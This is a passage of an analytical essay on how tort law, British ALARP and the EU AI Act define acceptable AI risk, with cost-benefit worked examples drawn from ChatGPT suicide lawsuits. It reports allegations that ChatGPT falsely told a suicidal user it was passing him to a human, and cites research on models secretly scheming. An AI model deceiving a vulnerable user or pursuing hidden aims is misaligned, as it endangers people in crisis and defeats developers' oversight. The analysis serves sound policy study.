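Break-even analysis can still narrow the question. Suppose that ChatGPT ended every conversation that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning and displayed a crisis line number. With 1.2 million users affected each week, that would mean about 62 million interruptions a year. If each interruption costs the user $5 in lost help, an invented figure, the burden is $312 million a year, and the cut-off breaks even if it averts 22 deaths. That is one death for every 2.8 million interruptions, or 0.03 percent of the 72,000 suicides expected among users. If each interruption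 cost $50, the break-even point would be 220 deaths, still only 0.3 percent of expected suicides.

The cut-off may be harder to justify than it looks on these figures, because the 22 deaths are a net figure and ending a conversation may also cause deaths. A person in crisis can take it as one more rejection. If one interruption in a million led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, the cut-off would cause 62 deaths a year and would have to prevent 84 to break even. The result depends far more on that one-in-a-million guess than on the price of a lost conversation.

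The Raines asked for a broader rule, a cut-off at any mention of suicide or self-harm. If that affected ten times as many people, the burden would rise to $3.1 billion, and the broader rule would have to avert about 198 more deaths than the narrower one. Those additional deaths would have to be averted among people who had shown no explicit sign of planning, so the broader rule would probably fail the test even if the narrower one passed comfortably.

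The formula is more favourable to the family when applied to one person. A precaution that cost a user $1,000 in lost help and privacy would be worth taking if it lowered that user's chance of death by more than 1 in 14,200. Someone who has described suicidal plans for months is likely at far higher risk than that, so even a modest reduction would be enough. The Raines allege that by March 2025 Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and that OpenAI's systems recorded this and could have detected the pattern across his conversations. If so, the formula should use the risk for a user with that history, which is much higher than the average user's.

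But they also allege that OpenAI's moderation software gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm risk of zero, so a cut-off based on one message at a time would have missed it. A cut-off that took his earlier messages into account might have acted weeks earlier.

The arithmetic therefore favours a safeguard that responds to accumulated warning signs over one that responds to a single word, but it does not show that the safeguard should end the conversation. The family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing him over to a human (McGuireWoods, 2025). A real handover would cost $10 per conversation, assuming 15 minutes of a trained person's time at $40 an hour. Offering it to all 1.2 million people a week would cost $624 million a year and break even if it prevented 44 deaths a year. That is twice as many as the cut-off would have to prevent, but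 a trained listener is much less likely to make matters worse.

### What courts do instead of arithmetic

Many lawyers would consider these calculations irrelevant because courts hardly ever do them. Hand himself put no numbers into his formula. He left open whether the barge's attendant had to be aboard at night, and said local custom might settle it. He held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse for the attendant's absence. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available.

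Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done and don't mention Hand's formula, as the law professor Stephen Gilles observed in *The Invisible Hand Formula* (1994). Another law professor, Richard Wright, went further in 2003 and called it a myth that courts decide negligence by the formula. On this view, a jury in the Raines' case would look at how other companies' chatbots handled self-harm and whether OpenAI kept to its own rules. Jurors don't need a VSL to judge a company that, days before a launch, dropped its rule against discussing self-harm.

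Custom is a poor guide in a new industry, though, since every company in it may be equally careless. Hand addressed this problem in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to hear the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held that custom is no excuse when an entire industry has been too slow to adopt a precaution.

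Defenders of the formula can also reply that it helps sort the evidence even when nobody can complete the calculation. The copyright filter suggests that the burden of a cut-off was low. Adam's months of messages bear on the probability of harm that OpenAI could see. The hundred or more times that ChatGPT told him to seek help bear on what a further precaution would have changed. OpenAI can argue that one more warning would have achieved nothing, and the Raines can argue that warnings had plainly failed and something stronger was due. The Raines also emphasize in their complaint how fast OpenAI's valuation grew, which may be evidence of motive but has no bearing on whether a cut-off was worth the burden.

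This reply seems right, as long as nobody treats the sorting as an answer. If the safeguard could either increase or reduce deaths, the formula does not settle the question, and under California's design test the company loses if it cannot show that its design did more good than harm.

### Duties that do not depend on the balance

Legislatures can avoid the problem by requiring specific safeguards outright. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a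 break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

An operator without a protocol can't defend itself by showing that a protocol would cost more than it saves. That makes the duty much easier to enforce than reasonable care, and a company can know before release whether it has complied. But compliance may achieve little. If OpenAI's account is accurate, ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, and referral is the one step the law specifies. Compliance is also not a defence to other claims under the law, so a company that meets its fixed duties can still be negligent.

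Somebody has to weigh costs and benefits before setting a duty, even if the company is not allowed to do so afterwards. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill would amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots, which is an argument about the burden on other users.

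Some plaintiffs want courts to treat older laws as fixed duties, so that they can establish negligence without weighing costs against risks. In four of the suits described in the coordination petition, they argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. But it would be hard to prove that a company did this deliberately when its chatbot also recommended crisis lines.

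The state attorneys general avoid this obstacle with a claim that requires no proof about any one death. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. A company could lose such a case even if it had taken every precaution Hand's test requires, because it had promised more safety in its marketing than it delivered.

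SB 243 may supply some of the missing evidence. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. Those reports will give a better count of people in danger than OpenAI's single estimate from 2025, but they will not show what happened to those people afterwards, which both the Raines and OpenAI would need to know.

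## ALARP from British coal mines to AI safety cases

In most of the chatbot lawsuits, the family has to show that a missing safeguard would have been worth its burden, whereas British safety law presumes that it would have been unless the company proves otherwise. Judges developed this rule, now known as ALARP, for coal mines, and some safety engineers want AI companies to apply it to their most advanced models.

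### A rock fall in a Welsh mine

Joseph Edwards propped up tunnels as a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales. In November 1947 he was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay with no props, and it contained a "glassy slant", a slippery layer that did not bind to the rock around it, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

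The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of mine roadways secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that this term was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and to do so before an accident. The owner was excused only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The National Coal Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

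Learned Hand had set out his negligence test two years earlier, and the two tests have the same form. If a measure costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L from P₀ to P₁, a British company may refuse it only if

C > F × (P₀ − P₁) × L

where F is the disproportion factor. Hand's test sets F at 1. It also leaves the injured person to prove the case, whereas in Britain the company has to prove that it was entitled to refuse. Since 1974 that has applied in criminal prosecutions for unsafe work as well.

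The requirement that disproportion be "gross" has less legal authority than its fame suggests. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords held that the owner of a gypsum mine was not liable for a roof fall caused by a rare fault in the rock. Lord Reid asked only whether the precaution would have been unreasonable in all the circumstances. HSE has nevertheless kept gross disproportion as its test.

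### Three bands of risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands, with rough boundaries based on a person's yearly chance of death:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

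A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. In the middle band, people tolerate the risk in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that it is ALARP. In the bottom band, HSE doesn't usually ask for further measures, but the company must still adopt any reasonably practicable one. The invented AI product with 100 million users has a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is well inside the bottom band. It would therefore still need its first safeguard, which saves five people a year at $4 million each.

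HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Around 2000, farming and forestry workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 13,000, far below the limit for workers. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year, a risk low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still enforced the gas rules firmly, partly because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

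HSE sets a stricter limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. An accident that kills exactly 50 at that frequency gives an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year. If 1,000 neighbours each faced the individual limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 0.1 deaths a year, ten times as many. HSE based the stricter limit on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable for people living near the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames. It warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of hazard.

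Public concern can also lead to stricter regulation than the number of deaths alone would. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although deaths at them had been rare. HSE said this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that put young people through such challenges. Society could expect the same standard from a company whose chatbot talks to teenagers.

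### How large a disproportion is gross?

HSE's rule-of-thumb factors range from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones, but other bodies use different figures. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for pipeline operators, recommends 10 unless a company has already set its own figure. The guide also says that Ireland's energy regulator requires at least 2 and wants a robust justification for anything below 10. According to slides from a pipeline operators' meeting (UKOPA, 2006), the factor is "rarely" more than about 30.

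The effect of the factor depends on the value it multiplies. The British guide values preventing a death at about £2.5 million, HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million adjusted for inflation. At $1.30 to the pound, that is $3.25 million, less than a quarter of the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses. A British company that applies a factor of 4 will therefore spend slightly less to avert a death than an American company that balances costs and benefits strictly. ALARP's reputation for strictness depends on factors closer to 10.

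Economists have asked why there should be a factor at all. In *ALARP*, Michael Jones-Lee and Terje Aven try to resolve the apparent conflict between gross disproportion and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein's argument against making people buy more safety than they want applies to any factor above 1, and the best answer is again that the people at risk usually don't pay. Edwards got none of what the Coal Board saved by not propping the wall, and a factor above 1 gives some weight to that unfairness.

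Defending the factor as a margin for error is less convincing. HSE already asks companies to use cautious estimates, so also using the factor to cover uncertainty counts the same caution twice.

### How a company justifies a refusal

A company starts by listing everything that could go seriously wrong and adopting recognised good practice for each hazard. According to HSE's draft checklist, which UKOPA keeps, the company cannot use a cost calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. It then estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the upper limit, because no calculation can justify a risk in the top band.

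If the risk is in the middle band, the company lists further measures and works out what each would cost. HSE lets it count installation, training, maintenance and any production it loses for good. If production is only delayed, so that the company sells the same oil later, it may count only the interest and any extra running costs. It must subtract savings, such as the cost of damage that the measure would prevent, and it cannot price a deluxe version where a standard one would do. A struggling firm has the same duty as a rich one, because the company's ability to afford the measure is irrelevant.

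Finally, the company divides the cost per death averted by the value of preventing a death. UKOPA illustrates this with invented figures for two stretches of gas pipeline. In a suburb, more frequent patrols have a ratio of 4.1, and concrete slabs laid over the pipe have a ratio of 3.4. Both are below 10, so the operator has not reduced the risk far enough and must do at least one of them. In the countryside, where the operator would need three times as much slabbing, the slabs have a ratio of 10.1. UKOPA calls this borderline and tells the operator to recheck its assumptions before refusing. Replacing the pipe with a thicker one has a ratio of 24.9, so the operator may refuse.

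The thicker pipe looks even worse as an upgrade from slabs. It costs £15,625 a year more and averts about 0.00003 more deaths a year, so the extra safety costs nearly £500 million per death averted, or about 200 times the value of preventing a death. UKOPA compares both options with doing nothing, which hides this. The order of comparison doesn't change the decision here, but it can in other cases.

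If the company can't estimate a measure's benefit well enough to calculate a ratio, the guide tells it to apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty alone doesn't justify doing nothing. The company also has to review its decisions to reject measures periodically, since costs and knowledge change.

### An AI model that inspects welds

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, several of whom work at HSE, examined a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. The researchers compared three arrangements: people read every image at £350 each, the model reads every image alone, or a person checks the welds that the model flags as seriously defective. If cracks are the only defect, having a person check the flagged welds is cheapest when more than 87.2 percent of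 welds are sound.

The person in that arrangement never sees the cracked welds that the model passed, so the check mainly prevents unnecessary repairs. Demonstrating ALARP would require looking for ways to catch the missed cracks.

Suppose a factory uses the model on 10,000 welds a year in boilers for blocks of flats, and 320 of the welds are cracked. At the tested error rate, the model misses 10 of them. If each missed crack has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a resident, the expected loss is 0.1 deaths a year. Spread over 2,000 residents, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 for each, near the top of the middle band. Good practice comes first, and these figures assume that the factory already follows it, for example by pressure-testing every boiler.

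Suppose the factory uses a disproportion factor of 2 when the risk is 1 in a million and 10 when it is 1 in 10,000, adding 4 for each tenfold increase in risk between the two. It first tests the measure with the lowest cost per death averted, then recalculates the risk and the factor after each measure it adopts.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Deaths averted a year | Benefit at £2.5 million | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor | Result |
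|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, separately trained model | £100,000 | 0.05 | £125,000 | 0.8 | 8.8 | Adopt |
| Pressure sensor on every boiler | £200,000 | 0.025 | £62,500 | 3.2 | 7.6 | Adopt |
| Inspector rereads the 1,000 most doubtful passes | £350,000 | 0.015 | £37,500 | 9.3 | 6.4 | Over the factor |
| Inspector rereads all 9,700 or so passes instead | £3.4 million | 0.025 | £62,500 | 54 | 6.4 | Refuse |

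Strict balancing at the British price would justify buying only the second model. ALARP would add the sensors, but so would strict balancing at the American price.

The factory does not have a compelling case for refusing to have the 1,000 doubtful welds reread, even though the ratio of 9.3 exceeds the disproportion factor of 6.4. HSE's draft checklist warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, and that a refusal is not compelling if it clears the disproportion factor by less than that. Here the margin is only about 1.5, and the error rate is based on just two missed cracks. The true rate could plausibly be three times as high, which would lower the ratio to 3.1, raise the disproportion factor to 8.3, and oblige the factory to pay for the rereading. The factory should either test the model on many more cracked welds or pay the inspector now. It can refuse to have all 9,700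 welds reread, because the cost would be grossly disproportionate even at the higher error rate.

The order of the tests matters because each measure lowers both the remaining risk and the factor. If the factory considered the rereading right after the second model, the ratio would be 4.7 against a factor of 7.6, and the factory would have to adopt the rereading. The sensors would then fail the test, with a ratio of 8 against a factor of 6. The residents would be slightly safer, with 0.02 expected deaths a year instead of 0.025, and the factory would pay £150,000 a year more. Testing the cheapest measures first is usually sensible, but it also helps a company that wants to avoid an expensive one, so a regulator should check the order.

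### The proposal for frontier models

Some researchers want AI companies to use the same rule. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended ALARP for high-risk AI systems, in place of a vague duty to match the state of the art. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, extends the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

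The paper is mainly about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced them in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. The York researchers object that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its final tests. They want AI developers to record the hazards they considered, what they did about each one, and who accepted the residual risk.

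They give the example of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported that a training method cut the rate of such behaviour from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The remainder is residual risk, and a named "risk owner" must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

ALARP appears in one short passage, about the problem that an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, so any chance of one would outweigh every benefit of releasing the model. According to the passage, ALARP eases this "conundrum" because the risk owner may release the model once further risk reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

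### When the loss has no limit

If the loss L in the ALARP inequality is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability at all has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to buy every such safeguard, however slight its effect. The researchers' solution works only if the risk owner stops multiplying probability by loss and relies on judgment, but then ALARP no longer provides a way to decide.

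A better solution is to make the loss finite. HSE's draft checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. Eliminating that risk over 25 years is worth only £8,200, or £82,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. The same arithmetic works for very large disasters. If each death is valued at £2.5 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of £20 quadrillion. A safeguard that reduced the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth £20 million a year, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to pay up to £200 million a year for it. This calculation leaves out future generations, but it limits how much the developer has to spend.

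The three bands present a bigger difficulty. HSE says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". If extinction belongs in that category, it falls in the top band, where a company may not use ALARP to justify a risk. HSE's limit for large accidents leads to a similar conclusion. The limit is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, and if the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes about 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion. HSE never meant the limit for such a case, but no developer could demonstrate a risk anywhere near that low.

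Somebody therefore has to decide whether a small chance of extinction is tolerable before ALARP can apply to it. The York researchers say that regulators, users and developers should agree on how much residual risk to tolerate, but they give the risk owner the final decision on each risk. That division of responsibility makes sense for a boiler factory, because its regulator has already set the limits. If no such limits exist for AI, a company that accepts a risk of extinction makes that decision on everyone's behalf.

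### What counts as practicable

HSE's inspectors rely mostly on good practice, but frontier AI has little of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these systems, and found that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management. The York researchers also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the regulations and industry standards that other engineers derive their safety requirements from.

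British practice allows for this. HSE tells companies with a new technology to follow whatever good practice exists, then compare the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, starting from the presumption that they will adopt any further measure. Many of these comparisons need no calculation, because the measure is obviously cheap and useful or obviously expensive and of little use. On that basis, a regulator could require a developer to fix a known flaw in a filter without anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

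A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. The York researchers warn of the same "paper safety" in AI. They propose building the safety argument alongside the model. That would help, but Nimrod's engineers missed the danger despite having far more experience of aircraft than anyone has of frontier models.

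A developer may argue that competition makes a safeguard impracticable if its rivals do without it. This argument has some support in HSE's guidance, under which a high standard does not become ALARP just because a few employers adopt it. If one laboratory tests its models for six months, its competitors need not do the same until the regulator recognises the practice. Without a regulator, an industry could leave good practice at whatever its members find convenient.

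How the developer counts the cost of delay matters even more. Suppose a developer expects to earn £1 billion a month from a new model, and a safety test would delay the release by a month. If customers wait, the cost is a month's interest on that revenue, about £3 million at 3.5 percent a year. If half of that month's revenue goes to rivals permanently, the cost is £500 million, more than 150 times as much. No disproportion factor that HSE has suggested is large enough to offset that difference.

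A regulator could use HSE's rules to reply in two ways. Costs should generally reflect the economic resources that a measure uses up, and revenue that moves to a rival is mostly a transfer between companies, so the regulator could reasonably leave it out. The developer might then argue that its customers would move to a less safe model. HSE considers a similar argument about railways, where higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. It says a train operator need not consider this, because the operator can't control or predict what passengers will do, and that the question is for the government. If regulators treated AI companies in the same way, a developer could not refuse a safety measure on the grounds that customers would move to a less safe competitor.

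### Who has to prove it

The disproportion factor also multiplies a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million a year and guards against an accident that would kill 10,000 people, a loss valued at £25 billion. Under strict balancing, the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by more than 1 in 500. With a factor of 10, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, neither threshold is much use by itself.

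The burden of proof settles such cases. A plaintiff who had to show that the reduction was large enough would lose on this evidence. Under ALARP, the developer must buy the safeguard unless it can show that the reduction is less than 1 in 5,000. This is the strongest argument for using ALARP for frontier models, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the company that creates the risk and is best placed to study it. A developer that believes a safeguard is useless has a reason to pay for the experiment that would prove it.

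Taken too far, the same argument would require endless safeguards, since anyone can propose one whose benefit can't be ruled out. HSE says ALARP does not require every theoretical measure, and that companies normally need to consider only reasonably foreseeable events, with an exception for very unlikely ones that could be catastrophic. Most frontier risks would fall under that exception, so a regulator would have to insist on some evidence that a safeguard works before asking the developer to prove that it is not worth the cost.

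ALARP also requires more of companies as safeguards get cheaper. Koessler and colleagues note that it may keep companies working to reduce risk, whereas a company that already meets a fixed limit has to do nothing more. In the boiler factory, rereading the 1,000 doubtful welds costs £350,000 and has a ratio of 9.3. If a new model could do the job equally well for £50,000, the ratio would fall to 1.3 and the factory would have to adopt it. But the standard does not rise automatically. HSE accepts that upgrading old equipment may cost too much, and it lets a company relax its controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people thought.

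These advantages depend on someone outside the company judging whether it has proved its case, as a court did with the Coal Board. A frontier developer that writes its own safety case, picks its own disproportion factor and appoints its own risk owner doesn't have to convince anyone else.

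## The EU duty to define acceptable AI risk

The European Union requires companies to reduce the risk from some AI products to an acceptable level, but it mostly lets them set that level. Article 9 of the AI Act imposes this requirement on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or prioritizes emergency patients. For the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, a voluntary Code of Practice calls for companies to define and justify their own criteria for accepting each major risk.

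### What Article 9 requires

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the text in force since July 2026. Under that text, the provider must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, until it "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". On a plain reading, both duties apply at once, so a provider whose risk is already acceptable must still adopt a feasible design that lowers it further. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance.

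The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* traces that phrase to the EU's rules on medical devices. Those rules define it as reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks, but the Commission left the definition out. The European Parliament proposed that providers should weigh safety measures against the system's benefits, and that risks should be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text contains neither proposal, but it does include Parliament's phrase "technically feasible". It also includes a sentence from the Council, which represents the member states, limiting the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information.

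The phrase "judged to be acceptable" does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and for most high-risk systems it also certifies its own compliance. National authorities can check afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers, so technical standards could have set the missing level of acceptable risk. The draft that the European standards bodies published in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Public comment on the German and English version closed on 11 November, according to the German standards body's listing (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

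No authority can enforce Article 9 yet. Its duties were to apply from August 2026, but in May the EU institutions agreed to postpone them. RadarFirst's *The EU's Latest AI Act Changes Signal a New Era* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for certain standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### Whether a provider may count the cost

Lawyers disagree about whether a provider may refuse a safeguard because it costs too much. Suppose the hypothetical product with 100 million users counted as high-risk. Strict balancing would require only the first of its two safeguards, while ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 would require both. A third safeguard that costs $500 million and averts one more death would fail both tests. But if "technically feasible" means whatever engineers can do, the provider would have to buy all three.

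The Commission has insisted on the strictest reading before. In 2010 it objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* reports that consultants advised clients to put the economics in a separate document, so manufacturers still weighed costs but regulators could no longer see how. American companies similarly learned to keep such calculations out of their files after the Ford Pinto case.

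Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a version of ALARP, including its test of gross disproportion. Other lawyers would allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since the legislators dropped "as far as possible" and made support for innovation one of the Act's aims. The opposing argument is that Parliament asked for an explicit balancing of measures against benefits, but the request failed. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which is a separate issue from the price of a safeguard. For example, a triage system that sent every patient straight to a doctor would be very safe but useless, and Article 9 does not require the provider to account for that lost benefit.

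The argument for letting providers consider cost is stronger, if only because they have to stop reducing risk at some point. ALARP also fits the legislative history better than strict balancing does, because the legislators kept a demanding phrase about feasibility and declined to add a general weighing of benefits. But the words "grossly disproportionate" do not appear in Article 9, and Teichmann's reading is a proposal that no court has tested.

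The Council's sentence about "reasonably" mitigated risks is a weak basis for either view. Read literally, it determines which risks Article 9 covers. A grave risk that no reasonable design change could reduce would fall outside the article, and the provider would not have to judge whether it was acceptable. The legislators probably did not want this.

Acceptable risk is even harder to define for harms to rights. Article 9 covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but Teichmann points out that the Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or loss of privacy. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 6 percent of qualified women and 4 percent of qualified men, the provider has no equivalent of the VSL to work out how much it should spend on closing the gap. Reducing the bias may also mean collecting more personal data about applicants, which adds to the privacy risk. The draft standard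 has a non-binding annex on acceptance criteria for such cases.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate the risks, and since 2025 they can show that they meet this duty by following the Code of Practice. Most large American developers signed the Code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

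A signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must define and justify acceptance criteria for each risk. These are normally measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one it has not yet reached. The signatory may use another kind of criterion if tiers do not suit the risk. It must leave a safety margin, and it may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable.

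The company makes that finding itself but must send its framework to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is more enforcement than Article 9 has, but the Commission still has no official level of acceptable risk to compare a company's criteria with. The Act requires measures for these models to be proportionate to the risks, so a company has a better textual argument for considering cost here than under Article 9.

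### The case for and against a fixed limit

The Code's preference for capability tiers resembles advice that Koessler and colleagues gave in 2024, although they think limits on risk itself are better in principle. One reason is that a company that commits to a limit in advance has less room for excuses later. Risk limits can also put different hazards in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and for manipulation may be ten times stricter about one than the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would reveal this even without a limit, but a limit obliges the company to act on the estimate. It also lets the company choose its safeguards, which gives engineers a reason to look for cheaper ones.

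Besides the scarcity of data, their main worry is that a limit encourages low estimates. If an estimate of 1 in 9,000 blocks a release and 1 in 11,000 permits it, someone will probably find grounds for 1 in 11,000. They suggest having separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack, so that nobody can steer the final figure, or having the regulator check the estimate. Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than anyone can foresee. They answer that a limit need only cover some effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company is responsible. They also address the objection that people will never agree on an acceptable level of risk, arguing that companies already choose one implicitly whenever they release a model.

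They therefore advise companies to use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to base release decisions mainly on those thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack that shuts down a city's hospitals. If about 50 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. The company then asks experts which abilities would push a model past that limit. The experts might answer that finding and exploiting new software flaws unaided would, but explaining known flaws would not. Finding and exploiting new flaws unaided then becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it. If safeguards would stop nine groups in ten, the model could raise the chance of success by up to 1 in 5,000 for each of the remaining five.

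The estimate of 50 groups is the weakest number in this calculation. If the true figure is 500, the permitted help per group falls tenfold and the threshold is wrong. The method doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it lets the company debate the number once, before any particular release depends on it, and lets outsiders see which assumption to challenge. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide which general requirements power plants need.

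### Frequency against number of deaths

A limit for large accidents must cover accidents of different sizes, so regulators often draw it as a line on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths in a single event, and the vertical axis how often such an event may happen. Both axes increase by factors of ten, and the line slopes downwards because worse accidents must be rarer. An estimate above the line exceeds the limit.

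The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000 divided by N². For 100 deaths, N is 10, so the limit is 1 in 10 million. A plant with a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 100 people exceeds this limit by a factor of ten. On a graph with deaths on the horizontal axis and yearly probability on the vertical axis, the plant would appear as a point above the line that marks the limit.

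| Deaths in one accident | Estimated yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Dutch limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | On the line |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 million | Ten times too likely |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in a billion | A hundred times too likely |

The expected loss is the same in every row, so a company that priced deaths at a constant VSL would spend the same amount to remove each risk. The Dutch line falls a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, so it gives deaths in a single large disaster more weight than the same number of deaths in small accidents.

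Other regulators would reach different results. The accident in the last row would be acceptable under a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances, which allows a chance below 1 in a million of killing 1,000 people. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, anything above 1 in a billion is unacceptable. An AI company could therefore get almost any answer it wanted by choosing which existing limit to copy.

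A provider could also accept more risk by dividing it into categories, each with its own limit. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. If a company split cyberattacks into ten categories and applied its original limit to each, it would allow itself ten times the risk. Article 9 guards against this by requiring the provider to judge the overall residual risk as well as the risk from each hazard.

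### What companies have written

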